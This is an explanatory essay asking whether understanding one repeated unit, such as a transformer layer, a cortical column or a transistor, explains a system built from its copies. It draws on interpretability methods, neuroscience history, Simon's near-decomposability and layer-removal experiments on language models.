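# Does understanding one repeated block explain a network built from its copies?

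## What is repeated, and what it would mean to understand it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets by gradual correction on examples. Engineers build most large neural networks by specifying one unit, stacking dozens of copies of it, and relying on training to make the copies useful. The transformer, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, is built this way. Some neuroscientists describe the mammalian cortex similarly, as one small circuit repeated across the whole sheet of tissue.

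If a network consists of one unit repeated ninety-six times, a researcher who understands one unit may have done most of the work of understanding the network. This would help mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain neural networks by their internal computations, because its explanations take a lot of effort to produce and usually cover a small part of one model. An explanation of one unit *carries over* if it correctly describes or predicts other units or the whole network, or lets people change them. Whether it carries over depends on what exactly repeats and what counts as an explanation.

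### The parts of a transformer

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Every layer adds its output to the vector at each token position, and this running sum is called the *residual stream*. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token that could come next. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and everything one layer passes to another goes through it.

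A *layer* has two parts, attention and then an MLP. The attention part consists of several *attention heads*, each of which moves information from some token positions to others. For every position, a head computes three short vectors from the residual stream, called the query, the key and the value. It compares each position's query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the matches into proportions that sum to one, and averages the values in those proportions. A final matrix converts the average back to the size of the residual stream, and the head adds the result to the stream. Heads in the same layer run independently, and their outputs add together.

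The *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) transforms each token position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, typically producing about four times as many numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a rough division of labour in which attention routes and combines information across positions, while MLPs often transform it and retrieve facts.

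One line of mathematics covers the whole stack:

h(l+1) = h(l) + f(h(l); w(l))

Here h(l) is the residual stream entering layer l, and w(l) is the set of that layer's weights. If a is the attention output, then f = a + MLP(h + a). The equation leaves out layer normalization, a rescaling step that for any fixed input mostly changes the size of each contribution. Every layer uses the same form of f with different weights.

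Applying the equation from the bottom layer to the top gives the final residual stream as the starting vector plus one contribution per layer. Each contribution depends on the ones before it. Layer 20's contribution, for example, is f evaluated at h(20), which already contains everything the layers below have added. Explaining the contributions separately and adding up the explanations would miss this dependence.

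The equation also separates two meanings of "understanding the block": understanding the shared function f, and understanding each layer's weights w(l). Anyone who has read the code knows f. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects, and that students learn to follow such code in an ordinary course. The trained network has millions of weights, all open to inspection, yet neither they nor anyone they knew felt able to say how it tells a cat from a dog. Interpretability researchers have explained many pieces of trained networks since 2019, so that verdict is dated, but the distinction still holds. Understanding f is easy and applies to every layer because all layers share it, while the open question concerns the weights w(l).

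### Five senses of "copy"

What we can learn about one copy by studying another depends on what they have in common, and people use the word "copy" for at least five different situations.

The layers of an ordinary transformer share a design but have different weights. Llama2-7B, an open language model from Meta, has 32 layers of 202 million weights each, which together make up more than nine tenths of the model. Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) note in *Transformer Layers as Painters* that the layers differ only in their place in the stack and in the values of their weights. The difference in weights matters a great deal, because those values hold everything the layers learned in training.

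A looped transformer sends the residual stream through the same block of layers several times. A model that runs 2 layers 8 times stores the weights of only two layers but has 16 "virtual layers", a term used in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026). In the update equation, w no longer changes from one loop to the next, but the input h still does.

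Some networks reuse the same weights across space. A convolutional network slides a small filter over an image, so a filter that responds to an edge in the top left corner also responds to the same edge in the bottom right. Ordinary transformers do this too, running the same MLP at every token position within a layer. A correct account of what that MLP does to a given vector therefore holds at every position in the layer, but it doesn't explain the MLP in the next layer.

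Training sometimes produces components that do the same job in different places, or in different models, although no one designed them to. These components share the *same learned type*. The standard example is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. Researchers group such components by behaviour after training, so they have to test how alike any two are. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak claim, that models converge on the same algorithms or patterns, from a strong one, that their internal representations converge as well. They find support for the weak claim in patterns that recur across models and tasks. The evidence for the strong claim comes mostly from similarity measures that have proved fragile.

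*Similar tissue.* Cortical columns, small vertical units of cortex with broadly similar cell types and wiring, are copies in the loosest sense, since no two match cell for cell. Lillicrap and Kording think it likely that genes specify the large-scale anatomy and the circuit motifs, while learning determines which neuron connects to which. They also warn against an analogy with physics. A few variables such as temperature and pressure can summarize a gas because its atoms are interchangeable and their past soon stops affecting them, but each cell in a brain may be unique, with a history going back to the animal's birth.

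The claim that a system is "one unit repeated" can be about its source code, its stored numbers, the outcome of its training or its anatomy. The layers of a looped transformer are copies in the strictest of these senses, while cortical columns are copies only in the weakest, so an argument that works for one may fail for the other.

### Features, ablation and activation patching

Researchers who want to say what a unit does need a vocabulary for its activity and some way of testing cause and effect.

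A *feature* is a direction or pattern in a network's activity that stands for something identifiable. Barez and colleagues require that its activity both predict the concept and causally affect how the model handles it. A well-known example is a direction in the residual stream that makes a model more or less likely to refuse a request. Finding this direction does not show that refusal is represented only there. Researchers look for directions because single neurons and attention heads tend to respond to several unrelated things. Some representations also seem to spread over several layers. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks do not naturally divide into neurons, heads or layers. If they are right, the block that engineers repeat may not be the unit in which an explanation is simplest, which is a problem for the shortcut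 however similar the copies are.

*Ablation* means removing or blanking a component to see what changes. The experimenter overwrites its output with zeros or, a little more carefully, with its average over many inputs. *Activation patching*, which is more selective, copies internal activity from one run into another to test what that activity causes. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, gives an example with three runs. In the first two, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". In the third, it processes the Colosseum sentence again, but the experimenter replaces the activity at one layer and position with the activity from the same place in the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activity was enough to carry the difference between the two landmarks. Whatever the two sentences share,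 such as their language, stays fixed and so doesn't affect the comparison.

Both methods can miss components that matter, especially in systems full of similar parts. Suppose either of two components can do a job alone. Ablating one changes nothing, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that it plays no role. If the job needs both, restoring only one of them in a broken run also changes nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, work through these cases and recommend choosing the direction of the patch accordingly. They also note that real language models contain backup heads, which take over when another head fails. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) quantifies the problem in an idealized setting where the output may depend on several sites through a polynomial of degree three. For one simple kind of connection, patching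 a single site at a time misses 30.0% of the dimensions of that class of interactions when there are two sites and 71.4% when there are five, so interactions are easier to overlook when there are more parts.

### Three grades of carrying over

Interpretability researchers want an explanation to do several things. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) compares these researchers to physicists who study the weather to understand, predict and possibly steer it. Sharkey and colleagues go further and define understanding by its uses. In their definition, a person understands a network's decision-making if knowing its mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve another practical goal such as controlling it. For repeated units, this gives three grades of understanding.

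- **Description.** What is true of one unit is also true of another. If a researcher has found that a head in layer 5 attends to the previous token, the same statement holds of some other head, and a check confirms it.
- **Prediction.** The explanation of the unit allows correct forecasts of what the whole system will do on new inputs. Barez and colleagues suggest a direct test: show people the explanation, ask them to predict the model's behaviour on inputs they have not seen, and subtract the score of people who had no explanation.
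- **Intervention.** The explanation identifies a change that works. The matching test counts how many more errors people manage to repair with the explanation than without it.

Predicting a network's behavior shows understanding only if the prediction comes from a description much shorter than the network. A full copy of the weights predicts the behavior perfectly, because one can run it, but nobody would call that an explanation.

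Someone can describe a repeated block completely and still be unable to predict what a network of its copies does. A NAND gate, for example, is a small electronic circuit with two inputs whose output is 0 when both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. This description is complete and holds for every NAND gate. If the output of one gate feeds both inputs of a second, the pair computes AND. If each gate's output instead feeds one of the other's inputs, the pair can store a bit, so its output depends on what happened earlier. The description of the single gate is true in both circuits, so telling them apart requires knowing the wiring, which is not part of any copy.

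In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) in effect ran a large version of this exercise. They used the standard methods of neuroscience to study a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I, while it ran three video games. The chip has 3,510 transistors of a single physical type. The behaviour of each transistor and all the connections between them were known exactly, which was enough for the simulation to run Donkey Kong. Yet the analyses did not recover the registers, the arithmetic unit or the cycle of fetching and executing instructions that engineering students learn about. The ablation results were misleading. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games and removing any one of 1,565 others had no effect, but some of the remainder were necessary for exactly one game. A naive reading would label those needed only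 for Donkey Kong "Donkey Kong transistors", but they belong to general-purpose circuits such as adders. Comparing the chip to a transformer is unfair in one respect, because a transistor does far less on its own than a transformer layer does, so more of the explanation lies in the wiring.

Successful intervention is a separate test of understanding, and the evidence here comes from language models. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) used a form of patching to find where GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, stores each of 652 facts, and then rewrote the facts by changing the weights of one layer at a time. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the fact's location raised this only to 94.8%. Edits at layer 6 almost always succeeded, even for facts that seemed to be stored elsewhere. An intervention can therefore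 work without the description that was supposed to justify it, so the grades of understanding don't have to be reached in order.

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar, 2026) reports the opposite failure in five open models that sometimes write a plus for a minus, or the reverse, in the middle of a calculation. The description carried over well: in all five, most of these errors took shape in the last quarter of the layers. But subtracting a "sign direction" from the residual stream flipped the wrong sign in anywhere from 4% to 93% of the errors, depending on the model and the task. Knowing where the sign was written did not indicate that Phi-4 would resist this intervention. Phi-4 had one of the most clearly located mechanisms, but about 15 of its layers wrote the sign redundantly, and with a much larger margin over the alternative.

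A small trial seems to be a better guide to an intervention's effects than the location of the representation. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) compared ways of forecasting whether pushing a model's activity in a chosen direction would change its behaviour without unwanted side effects. Location added little to the forecast, but the model's response to a weak push predicted most of what stronger pushes would do. This held in three models.

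## Three views and the questions that divide them

People who study systems of repeated units disagree about where to look for an explanation. Some hold the *unit view*, that the unit is the main thing to explain because the rest of the system is more of the same. Others hold the *wiring view*, that the units only provide a vocabulary and the explanation lies in how they connect. A third group holds the *whole-system view* and expects a large system to need concepts that apply to none of its units. Few people hold any of these views in a pure form, and some of the best-known advocates have argued for more than one.

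### The unit view

Douglas and Martin (2007), in *Mapping the Matrix*, describe the idea that the cortex consists of copies of one circuit as a simplifying hypothesis that has existed since the anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal, a century earlier. Its most influential version came from Vernon Mountcastle, a physiologist at Johns Hopkins University who in the 1950s recorded from single neurons in the touch area of the cat's cortex. When he lowered an electrode straight down, nearly all the neurons along its path responded to the same kind of stimulus, such as pressure on the skin or rotation of a joint, at about the same place on the body. When he lowered it at 45 degrees, the place shifted gradually. As Haueis recounts in *The life of the cortical column* (2016), Mountcastle inferred that the neurons were arranged in vertical columns at most half a millimetre wide. The idea met so much scepticism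 that his co-workers asked him to leave their names off the paper.

In 1978 Mountcastle extended it to the whole neocortex, the layered sheet that makes up most of the human brain. The internal structure looked much the same everywhere. A narrow cylinder of tissue contained about 110 neurons in area after area, and neurons in the developing brain climb the same kind of radial scaffold to reach their places. Areas plainly differed in where their inputs came from and where their outputs went. Mountcastle concluded that these outside connections make a patch of cortex visual or motor, and that all patches process what they receive in a qualitatively similar way. Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle* reproduces a passage in which he wrote that there is "nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex, nor sensory about the sensory ...". Working out the local circuit in any one place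 would therefore be "of great generalizing significance", because the explanation would carry over to the entire cortex.

The weak point is the inference that areas with similar anatomy work in similar ways. The anatomy itself is only roughly uniform. *Toward a Universal Cortical Algorithm* (2014), which favours the hypothesis, lists differences between areas in connectivity, cell density and layer thickness, and describes a common template repeated "with some modification". *A Theory of How Columns in the Neocortex Enable Learning* (Hawkins, Ahmad and Cui, 2017) also favours the hypothesis but concedes that it remains controversial, partly because nobody has identified what a column does.

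Mountcastle was more careful than many of his followers. In *Dynamic Neuronal Operations within the Somatic Sensory Cortex* (1988), he admitted that no one could precisely define the operation of any small cortical area, and he listed as an open question whether operations differ between areas. He also claimed only that modules are alike within one major structure, such as the neocortex, and said that they differ between major structures. *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences* (2012) reports that many neuroscientists took the column hypothesis more or less as fact, whereas Haueis writes that most would now dispute that the cortex works through uniform vertical bands of cells. Haueis and Margulies (2026), in *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*, use the column as their example of a concept that the field may need to retire or replace.

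Jeff Hawkins, the founder of the research company Numenta, makes a stronger claim than Mountcastle did, that all columns run one algorithm. "Algorithm" is Hawkins's word. Mountcastle wrote of a similar processing function, as Information Philosopher points out, and never said what the algorithm might be. Hawkins's book *A Thousand Brains* (2021) adds an argument from evolution. The human neocortex expanded within a few million years, which is probably too little time for evolution to have invented many complex abilities one by one, but enough to copy something that already existed. People also write software and make ice cream, which no ancestor was under pressure to do, so whatever evolution copied must be general-purpose. Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025) likewise conclude in *Thousand-Brains Systems* that mammals evolved flexible intelligence by replicating a semi-independent module.

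This is a good reason to expect copying, but a weaker reason to expect the copies to stay alike, because copies often diverge as they evolve. Many duplicated genes, for example, now do different jobs. Hawkins can answer that the copies all learn in the same way, and that visual and language areas differ because they learn from different data. That is plausible, but it changes what understanding one column would tell us about the others. The layers of a transformer also all learn by the same procedure, and this tells us little about what any particular layer has learned. If columns are alike only in how they learn, understanding one might show an engineer how to build something similar without telling a psychologist anything about how an adult brain processes speech.

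The unit view must also explain the cortex's many long-range connections. *A Framework for Intelligence and Cortical Function Based on Grid Cells* (Hawkins, Lewis and colleagues, 2019) cites one estimate that 40% of all possible connections between cortical regions exist. Hawkins and colleagues propose that every column learns complete objects, whereas in the usual picture early regions detect simple features and later regions combine them until, several steps up, cells respond to whole objects. Their idea depends on grid cells, neurons near the hippocampus that fire at regularly spaced positions as an animal moves. Because the positions repeat, one group of grid cells is not enough to identify where the animal is, but several groups with different spacings are. Ten groups that each distinguish 20 positions allow 20^10 combinations, or about 10 trillion. If columns contain similar cells,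 a column that receives input from one fingertip could learn a coffee cup as the finger moves, by pairing what the finger feels with its location on the cup.

The long-range connections then let columns that are sensing the same cup share their guesses and quickly settle on one answer, which Hawkins and colleagues call voting. A single column could recognize the cup without help, given more movement, so the connections only save time, as the unit view requires. Several experiments have found grid-like activity in parts of the cortex, but the proposal that every column has it is a conjecture. *The Thousand Brains Project* (Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins, 2024) describes a computer system, Monty, that follows the same plan.

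The layers of an artificial network are known to share a design, and training may also repeatedly produce the same learned structures. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three claims about neural networks, based mostly on InceptionV1, an image classifier. They claimed that features are the fundamental units, that weights connect features into *circuits*, and that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks, a claim known as *universality*. They called all three speculative and compared them with Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells from 1839, two of which survived and one of which turned out to be badly wrong.

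Their best example is the curve detector, a neuron that responds to a curved edge in one orientation. Curve detectors come in families whose members together cover all orientations, and Olah and colleagues found them in every non-trivial vision model they had carefully examined. The connections that build one member of a family reappear, rotated, in the others, so an account of one carries over to the rest. Olah and colleagues call such recurring arrangements *motifs*. They reported seeing "the same abstract patterns over and over". The Transformer Circuits Thread, a later series of articles on language models, quotes this remark as a reason for building more abstract descriptions on top of circuits.

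If universality holds widely, researchers can explain a type of component once and then only have to recognize it. But curve detectors are a favourable case, because almost any system that learns to see will need to find curves. It is much less clear that two networks would learn the same mechanism for sarcasm. The recurring unit is also much smaller than a layer, so a layer could consist entirely of familiar motifs and still contain a different set of them from every other layer.

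### The wiring view

The same work on curve detectors is the clearest example of explanation by connections. In InceptionV1, a 5 × 5 grid of weights links an early, cruder curve detector to a later one of the same orientation. The strong positive weights lie along the shape of the curve, so the later neuron becomes active when the earlier one detects pieces of curve in the right places. Olah and colleagues tested this explanation by setting all the weights of the circuit by hand to match it, and the result behaved much like the original detectors. The explanation refers to features, but most of it concerns the weights between them.

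Reading connections in this way requires units with clear meanings, which many neurons lack. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. As Olah and colleagues note, if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately. On the wiring view, then, researchers first need to find units with clear meanings, but this is the smaller part of the job.

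Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, gave the general argument in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He observed that complex systems usually consist of a few kinds of parts in many arrangements. His examples include proteins, whose enormous variety comes from only twenty amino acids. A chemist who knew everything about those twenty would still need to know their order to tell one protein from another.

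Simon also used a story about two watchmakers to explain his theory of why complex systems come in nested parts. Both make watches of 1,000 pieces and have to put down their work whenever the phone rings. Tempus assembles each watch in one go, so it falls apart if he is interrupted before finishing. Hora builds stable groups of ten pieces, joins ten groups into a larger one, and then joins ten of those, so an interruption destroys at most a few minutes' work. Suppose the chance of a call is 1% each time either of them adds a piece. Tempus then finishes a watch without interruption with probability 0.99^1000, about 4 in 100,000, while Hora completes a group of ten about nine times in ten. Simon calculated that Tempus would need roughly 4,000 times as long per watch. He expected evolution to favour systems with stable intermediate parts for the same reason.

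Nested parts help an investigator only if they can be studied separately, and Simon stated when they can be. He called a system *nearly decomposable* if the interactions between its parts are weak, but not negligible, compared with the interactions inside them. Each part of such a system behaves almost as it would alone in the short run, and in the long run the other parts affect it only through aggregate quantities such as averages.

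Simon's illustration was heat moving through a building with thick walls between the rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. Take two rooms, A and B, with two cubicles each. Heat passes between cubicles in the same room at rate k, and between each cubicle and its counterpart in the other room at rate ε. The temperature of the first cubicle in room A changes according to

dT(A1)/dt = k(T(A2) − T(A1)) + ε(T(B1) − T(A1))

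and the other three cubicles have matching equations. Averaging the two equations for each room makes the k terms cancel. The difference D between the average temperatures of the rooms then follows dD/dt = −2εD, whatever happens among the cubicles. Differences between cubicles in one room shrink at a rate of about 2k.

With k = 1 and ε = 0.01 per minute, a difference within a room halves in about 20 seconds, while the difference between the rooms takes about 35 minutes to halve. You can therefore ignore room B when studying room A for a minute, and ignore differences between cubicles in the same room when studying the building for an hour. If ε is as large as k, both kinds of difference fade at a similar pace, and you can't ignore either one.

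It is unclear whether transformers meet this condition. All layers share the residual stream, so the design does not isolate them from one another. Training may partly isolate them by making most layers insensitive to most of what the others write, but this has to be measured. The analogy is also imperfect because a stack of layers runs once from bottom to top, with no distinction between a short and a long run. The nearest equivalent to the condition would be that a change inside one block affects later blocks only weakly, or only through a few summary quantities. The condition fails for a pair of components when the later one depends closely on exactly what the earlier one wrote, as in composition.

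Mountcastle belongs partly in this camp. The modules he described in 1988 form "precisely connected distributed systems" that link distant structures, and he asked whether perception might reside in the activity of such systems rather than in any one area. He had described four neighbouring areas of the touch cortex in detail, but wrote that nobody had any idea how their outputs combine into the perception of a touched object. He had high hopes for the local circuit but did not expect it to explain this.

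### The whole-system view

Philip Anderson, a physicist who worked on solids, defended the third position in *More Is Different* (1972). He accepted that everything obeys the laws of fundamental physics, but he denied that someone who knows those laws can start from them and reconstruct what large collections of particles do. He argued that new properties appear at each level of size and complexity, and that understanding them takes new concepts and as much inventiveness as the level below did. One of his examples was superconductivity, which physicists explained only about thirty years after they had all the laws they needed to do so.

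Anderson's main argument concerned symmetry. A molecule of ammonia is a flat triangle of three hydrogen atoms with a nitrogen atom to one side. The laws of physics are the same for both sides, and the nitrogen atom passes back and forth through the triangle tens of billions of times a second, so on average the molecule is as symmetric as the laws are. Heavier molecules of the same shape flip more slowly. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, does not flip at all in practice, and stays left-handed or right-handed depending on how it was made. The same laws govern ammonia and sugar, but a description of the sugar must include its handedness, which nothing about the ammonia molecule would have suggested.

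This is a hard case for the unit view because electrons are exact copies of one another. Even the strictest repetition doesn't guarantee that an account of the unit will yield an account of the whole. Anderson gives reasons to expect that a large system needs its own concepts, but no assurance that they will be simple or that anyone will find them. Physicists did find compact new concepts for superconductors, helped by the fact that the particles were interchangeable. Neurons and layers that have each learned something different may not allow any such summary.

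Jonas and Kording's microprocessor study is the best-known attempt to test such worries on a system whose workings are already known. Besides disabling transistors one at a time, they applied several other standard analyses to the simulated chip.

- They gave the wiring diagram to an algorithm designed to find cell types and repeated circuits in brain tissue. It found a circuit that repeats across the bits of the chip's registers, which are its small internal stores. It also sorted the physically identical transistors into several types, which differed only in where they sat in the design.
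- They compared how often each transistor switched on with the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen, as physiologists compare a neuron's firing with a stimulus. Some transistors seemed finely tuned to brightness. None has anything to do with brightness except through a long and indirect chain of operations.
- They averaged the activity over regions of the chip and obtained rhythms that resembled those of brain recordings.
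- They reduced the activity of all the transistors to a handful of patterns. Some of these followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory, which are real parts of how it works, though a small part.

The wiring analysis matters most here because it found a repeated unit. Knowing that the same small circuit occurs once for each bit did not reveal that the circuits together hold a number, or what the processor does with it. Understanding this requires the idea of a register.

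Defenders of neuroscience reply, among other things, that methods meant for brains could fail on a chip because it is deterministic, runs to a clock, and has one kind of component where a brain has hundreds. Jonas and Kording raised this objection themselves. They answered that the chip is also far smaller than a brain and completely accessible, so methods that are supposed to reveal how an unknown system processes information should have revealed more about it than they did.

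A better reply is that the experiments were crude. Each of the three video games uses nearly everything the processor can do. A physiologist would normally vary one thing at a time, and comparing programs that differ by a single instruction might well have identified the adder. This criticism particularly weakens the results on disabled transistors.

People also do work out how chips function from their physical structure. The simulation existed because enthusiasts in the Visual6502 project had photographed the chip under a microscope and traced its circuits. Someone who knows what a logic gate looks like can continue from there to adders and registers. The engineers' own explanation is a hierarchy of the kind Simon described, from transistors to gates and from gates to larger units. So the study shows that standard analyses did not find the parts for people who lacked, or pretended to lack,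 the concepts of computer engineering. It doesn't show that the chip can't be explained by its parts. The handwritten curve circuit is encouraging by comparison, but researchers already know to look for curves in a vision model, while nobody would get the idea of a register from watching Donkey Kong.

### Six questions

The views make different predictions on six points, and evidence from a single system can support different views on different points. For example, curve detectors recur across models, as the unit view predicts, but connections largely explain them.

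*Do copies do the same work?* The unit view predicts that they do, apart from differences in input. In the strong form of this view, one copy could replace another with little damage. In a weaker form, the copies share only a way of learning, so the replacement would first have to learn its new job. On the wiring view, a unit's work depends on its place, so swapping two units should do harm even if they have much in common. On the whole-system view, a complete list of what every copy does would still not explain the behaviour of the whole, but this view makes no firm prediction about swaps.

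*Does the mechanism lie inside units or between them?* If it lies inside, a single unit should keep most of the ability on its own, like the column that can recognize a cup from one fingertip. If it lies between units, cutting the right connection should remove the ability even though both units are intact. On the whole-system view, many abilities depend on so many units at once that neither test will give a clear result.

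*Does a label for a type transfer?* Suppose researchers have studied one induction head thoroughly and then find another that passes the same behavioural test. Strong universality implies that whatever else they know about the first head is also true of the second. Under the wiring view, they should expect the behaviour to transfer but not the head's role in the model, because that role depends on which later components use the head's output. The whole-system view raises a more basic doubt, that the label may reflect the test more than the component, as the label "tuned to brightness" did for the transistors.

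*Do identical weights imply identical computation?* In one sense they must, since a block with fixed weights always gives the same output for the same input. But the block of a looped transformer receives a different input on each loop. On the unit view, every loop should still perform the same kind of step, such as a small improvement to a draft answer. On the wiring view, the block's job can change from loop to loop, because the residual stream carries what earlier loops wrote, which can in effect indicate the stage the block has reached. On the whole-system view, the important facts are about the sequence of loops, such as whether it settles at a fixed point, which is not a property of any single application of the block.

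*How regular must the wiring be?* Describing a crystal of any size takes only a description of one cell and a rule for placing the next. The unit view requires something like this regularity, or connections that matter little, as in Hawkins's voting. If the connections are irregular and strong, they have to be described one by one, and the wiring view predicts that the explanation will grow with their number. Anderson's examples suggest that regular wiring is not enough, since crystals and superconductors are very regular and explaining them still required new concepts. Regularity probably makes such concepts easier to find, though.

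*Do partial explanations add up?* On the unit view they should, because each new unit is another instance of something already understood, and small errors stay small. On the wiring view, explanations of separate layers can be combined if the layers interact weakly, which is Simon's requirement. Otherwise, the combinations of layers need explanations too. On the whole-system view, beyond a certain size the sum will stop being useful even if every explanation in it is correct, and forecasting what the system will do will take a description in different terms.

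## Removing, reordering and repeating the layers of a trained model

If the strong form of the unit view is right, one layer of a trained transformer can replace another with little damage. Researchers can test this on open models because the residual stream has the same size at every layer, so any layer can take the output of any other. They delete layers, change their order or run some of them twice, usually without further training, and measure how much the model's predictions change.

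### Deleting a layer or swapping two neighbours

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones at every depth of eight models, four from the GPT-2 family and four from the Pythia family, with between 12 and 48 layers each. To delete a layer, they set its output to zero, which left the residual stream unchanged at that point. To swap two neighbours, they ran the later layer first, for example layer 11 before layer 10. On a million tokens of text, the altered models' top predictions matched the original's 72–95% of the time.

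Changes at the two ends of the stack caused most of the damage. Deleting or moving the first layer ruined every model, leaving its probability spread thinly over a great many tokens. Lad and colleagues infer that the first layer is an extension of the embedding, the table that turns each token into its starting vector. In some models, swapping the last two layers was about as harmful, though the GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions. In the middle of the stack, swapping two neighbouring layers did less harm than deleting one.

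Keeping 95% of single-token predictions is less impressive for longer answers. If each token independently has a 5% chance of changing, a 50-token answer stays exactly the same only about 8% of the time. Many of the changes would be harmless synonyms, but one wrong digit in a calculation can make the result wrong.

Sun and colleagues removed runs of middle layers from Llama2-7B and from BERT-Large, an older 24-layer model that fills in missing words. Scores fell gradually as the runs got longer, and fastest on mathematical word problems and science exam questions. Plots of score against the percentage of layers removed looked much the same for Llama2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. Some training afterwards can repair part of the damage. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, cut out a block of similar layers and then briefly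 fine-tuned the model. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, report that Gromov's team could remove half the layers with no significant effect on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but that doing so hurt performance on mathematics.

Removing a layer's attention part does less damage than removing its MLP. *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping* reports that Llama-3-70B lost only 1.8% of its performance without half of its attention parts, whereas removing MLPs was catastrophic. The same redundancy in attention appeared in untrained models with random weights. Some of a model's tolerance for removal therefore comes from its design, in which attention outputs are small compared with the residual stream, and is not evidence of what the layers have learned.

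How much a layer seems to matter also depends on how it is tested. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) found that different tasks rely on different depths, and that the choice of metric and model changes which layers look important. A finding that a certain layer is redundant may therefore not hold for other tasks, metrics or models.

### Four proposed stages

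Lad and colleagues explain the uneven damage by dividing the layers into four stages. They looked for signs of each stage in up to 16 models, including some from the Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Phi families.

During *detokenization*, the first few layers join neighbouring tokens into words and names. The main evidence is that attention heads in early layers put much of their attention on the few tokens just before the current one, while heads in deeper layers put less there. In Pythia 2.8B, one early head carries information from the first pieces of a long word to its last piece, and behaves differently on tokens that don't form a word.

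In the next stage, *feature engineering*, the layers compute what the words mean in context. Lad and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activity of each layer to detect whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. Its accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then declined. They then checked whether the model's next-token prediction was already clear at that point, using the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final readout to the residual stream at an earlier layer. The logit lens still gave very uncertain predictions in the layers where the classifier did best.

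In the *prediction ensembling* stage, which starts at about the midpoint, the logit lens's predictions move steadily towards the model's final prediction. Around the same depth, "prediction neurons", whose output weights strongly raise the scores of a small set of tokens, begin to appear in the MLPs. They are most common about 85% of the way through the network. Lad and colleagues took 32 neurons that raise or lower the scores of words ending in "-ing" and trained classifiers on them to predict whether the next token would have that ending. Classifiers that used groups of neurons did better than those that used any single neuron, and sometimes better than the model itself.

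In the last stage, *residual sharpening*, the model lowers the scores of unlikely tokens. Neurons that do this come to outnumber prediction neurons, and the MLP outputs grow. Lad and colleagues also ran each layer of a five-layer block twice in a row. This made the final predictions more confident when the block came from the second half of the model.

The evidence for feature engineering is the weakest of the four, because a classifier can show that a layer contains information but not that the model uses it. The logit lens can also mislead. *Is One Layer Enough?* (Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger, 2026) studied transformers that make predictions from tables of data and trained a separate readout for every layer. These readouts predicted well from early layers where the model's own readout failed. A layer that seems to be without a clear prediction through the logit lens may therefore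 contain a good one in a form that the final readout can't use. Lad and colleagues themselves say that the boundaries between stages are approximate and that one layer may take part in several stages.

If the division into stages is roughly right, an explanation of one layer is most likely to carry over to other layers in the same stage. Lad and colleagues measured how similarly the layers of a model represent the same inputs and found blocks of neighbouring layers with similar representations. But similar representations are a weak guide to what each layer does. Every layer passes on nearly everything it receives, so its output will resemble its input even if the small contribution it adds is unlike any other layer's.

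### Why tolerance of reordering does not make layers alike

Sun and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether layers are interchangeable. They replaced a run of middle layers with copies of the central one, which did more damage than any other change they tried. Scores soon dropped to the level of random guessing, well below those of a model that skipped the same layers. Running the middle layers in reverse did less harm than skipping them, and running them in random order did less still.

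Some algebra explains how a model can survive a new order and fail when one layer replaces others. Suppose two neighbouring layers add f1 and f2 to the residual stream h. The trained order and the swapped order give

trained: h + f1(h) + f2(h + f1(h))

swapped: h + f2(h) + f1(h + f2(h))

If neither layer reacts much to what the other wrote, both orders give roughly h + f1(h) + f2(h), even if the functions f1 and f2 are completely different, because addition can be done in any order. Replacing the second layer with a copy of the first gives roughly h + 2f1(h), which is close to the original result only if f1 and f2 are nearly equal. So if a model still works after two layers are swapped, that is evidence that the layers are independent, but only a model that still works after the substitution would give evidence that they are alike.

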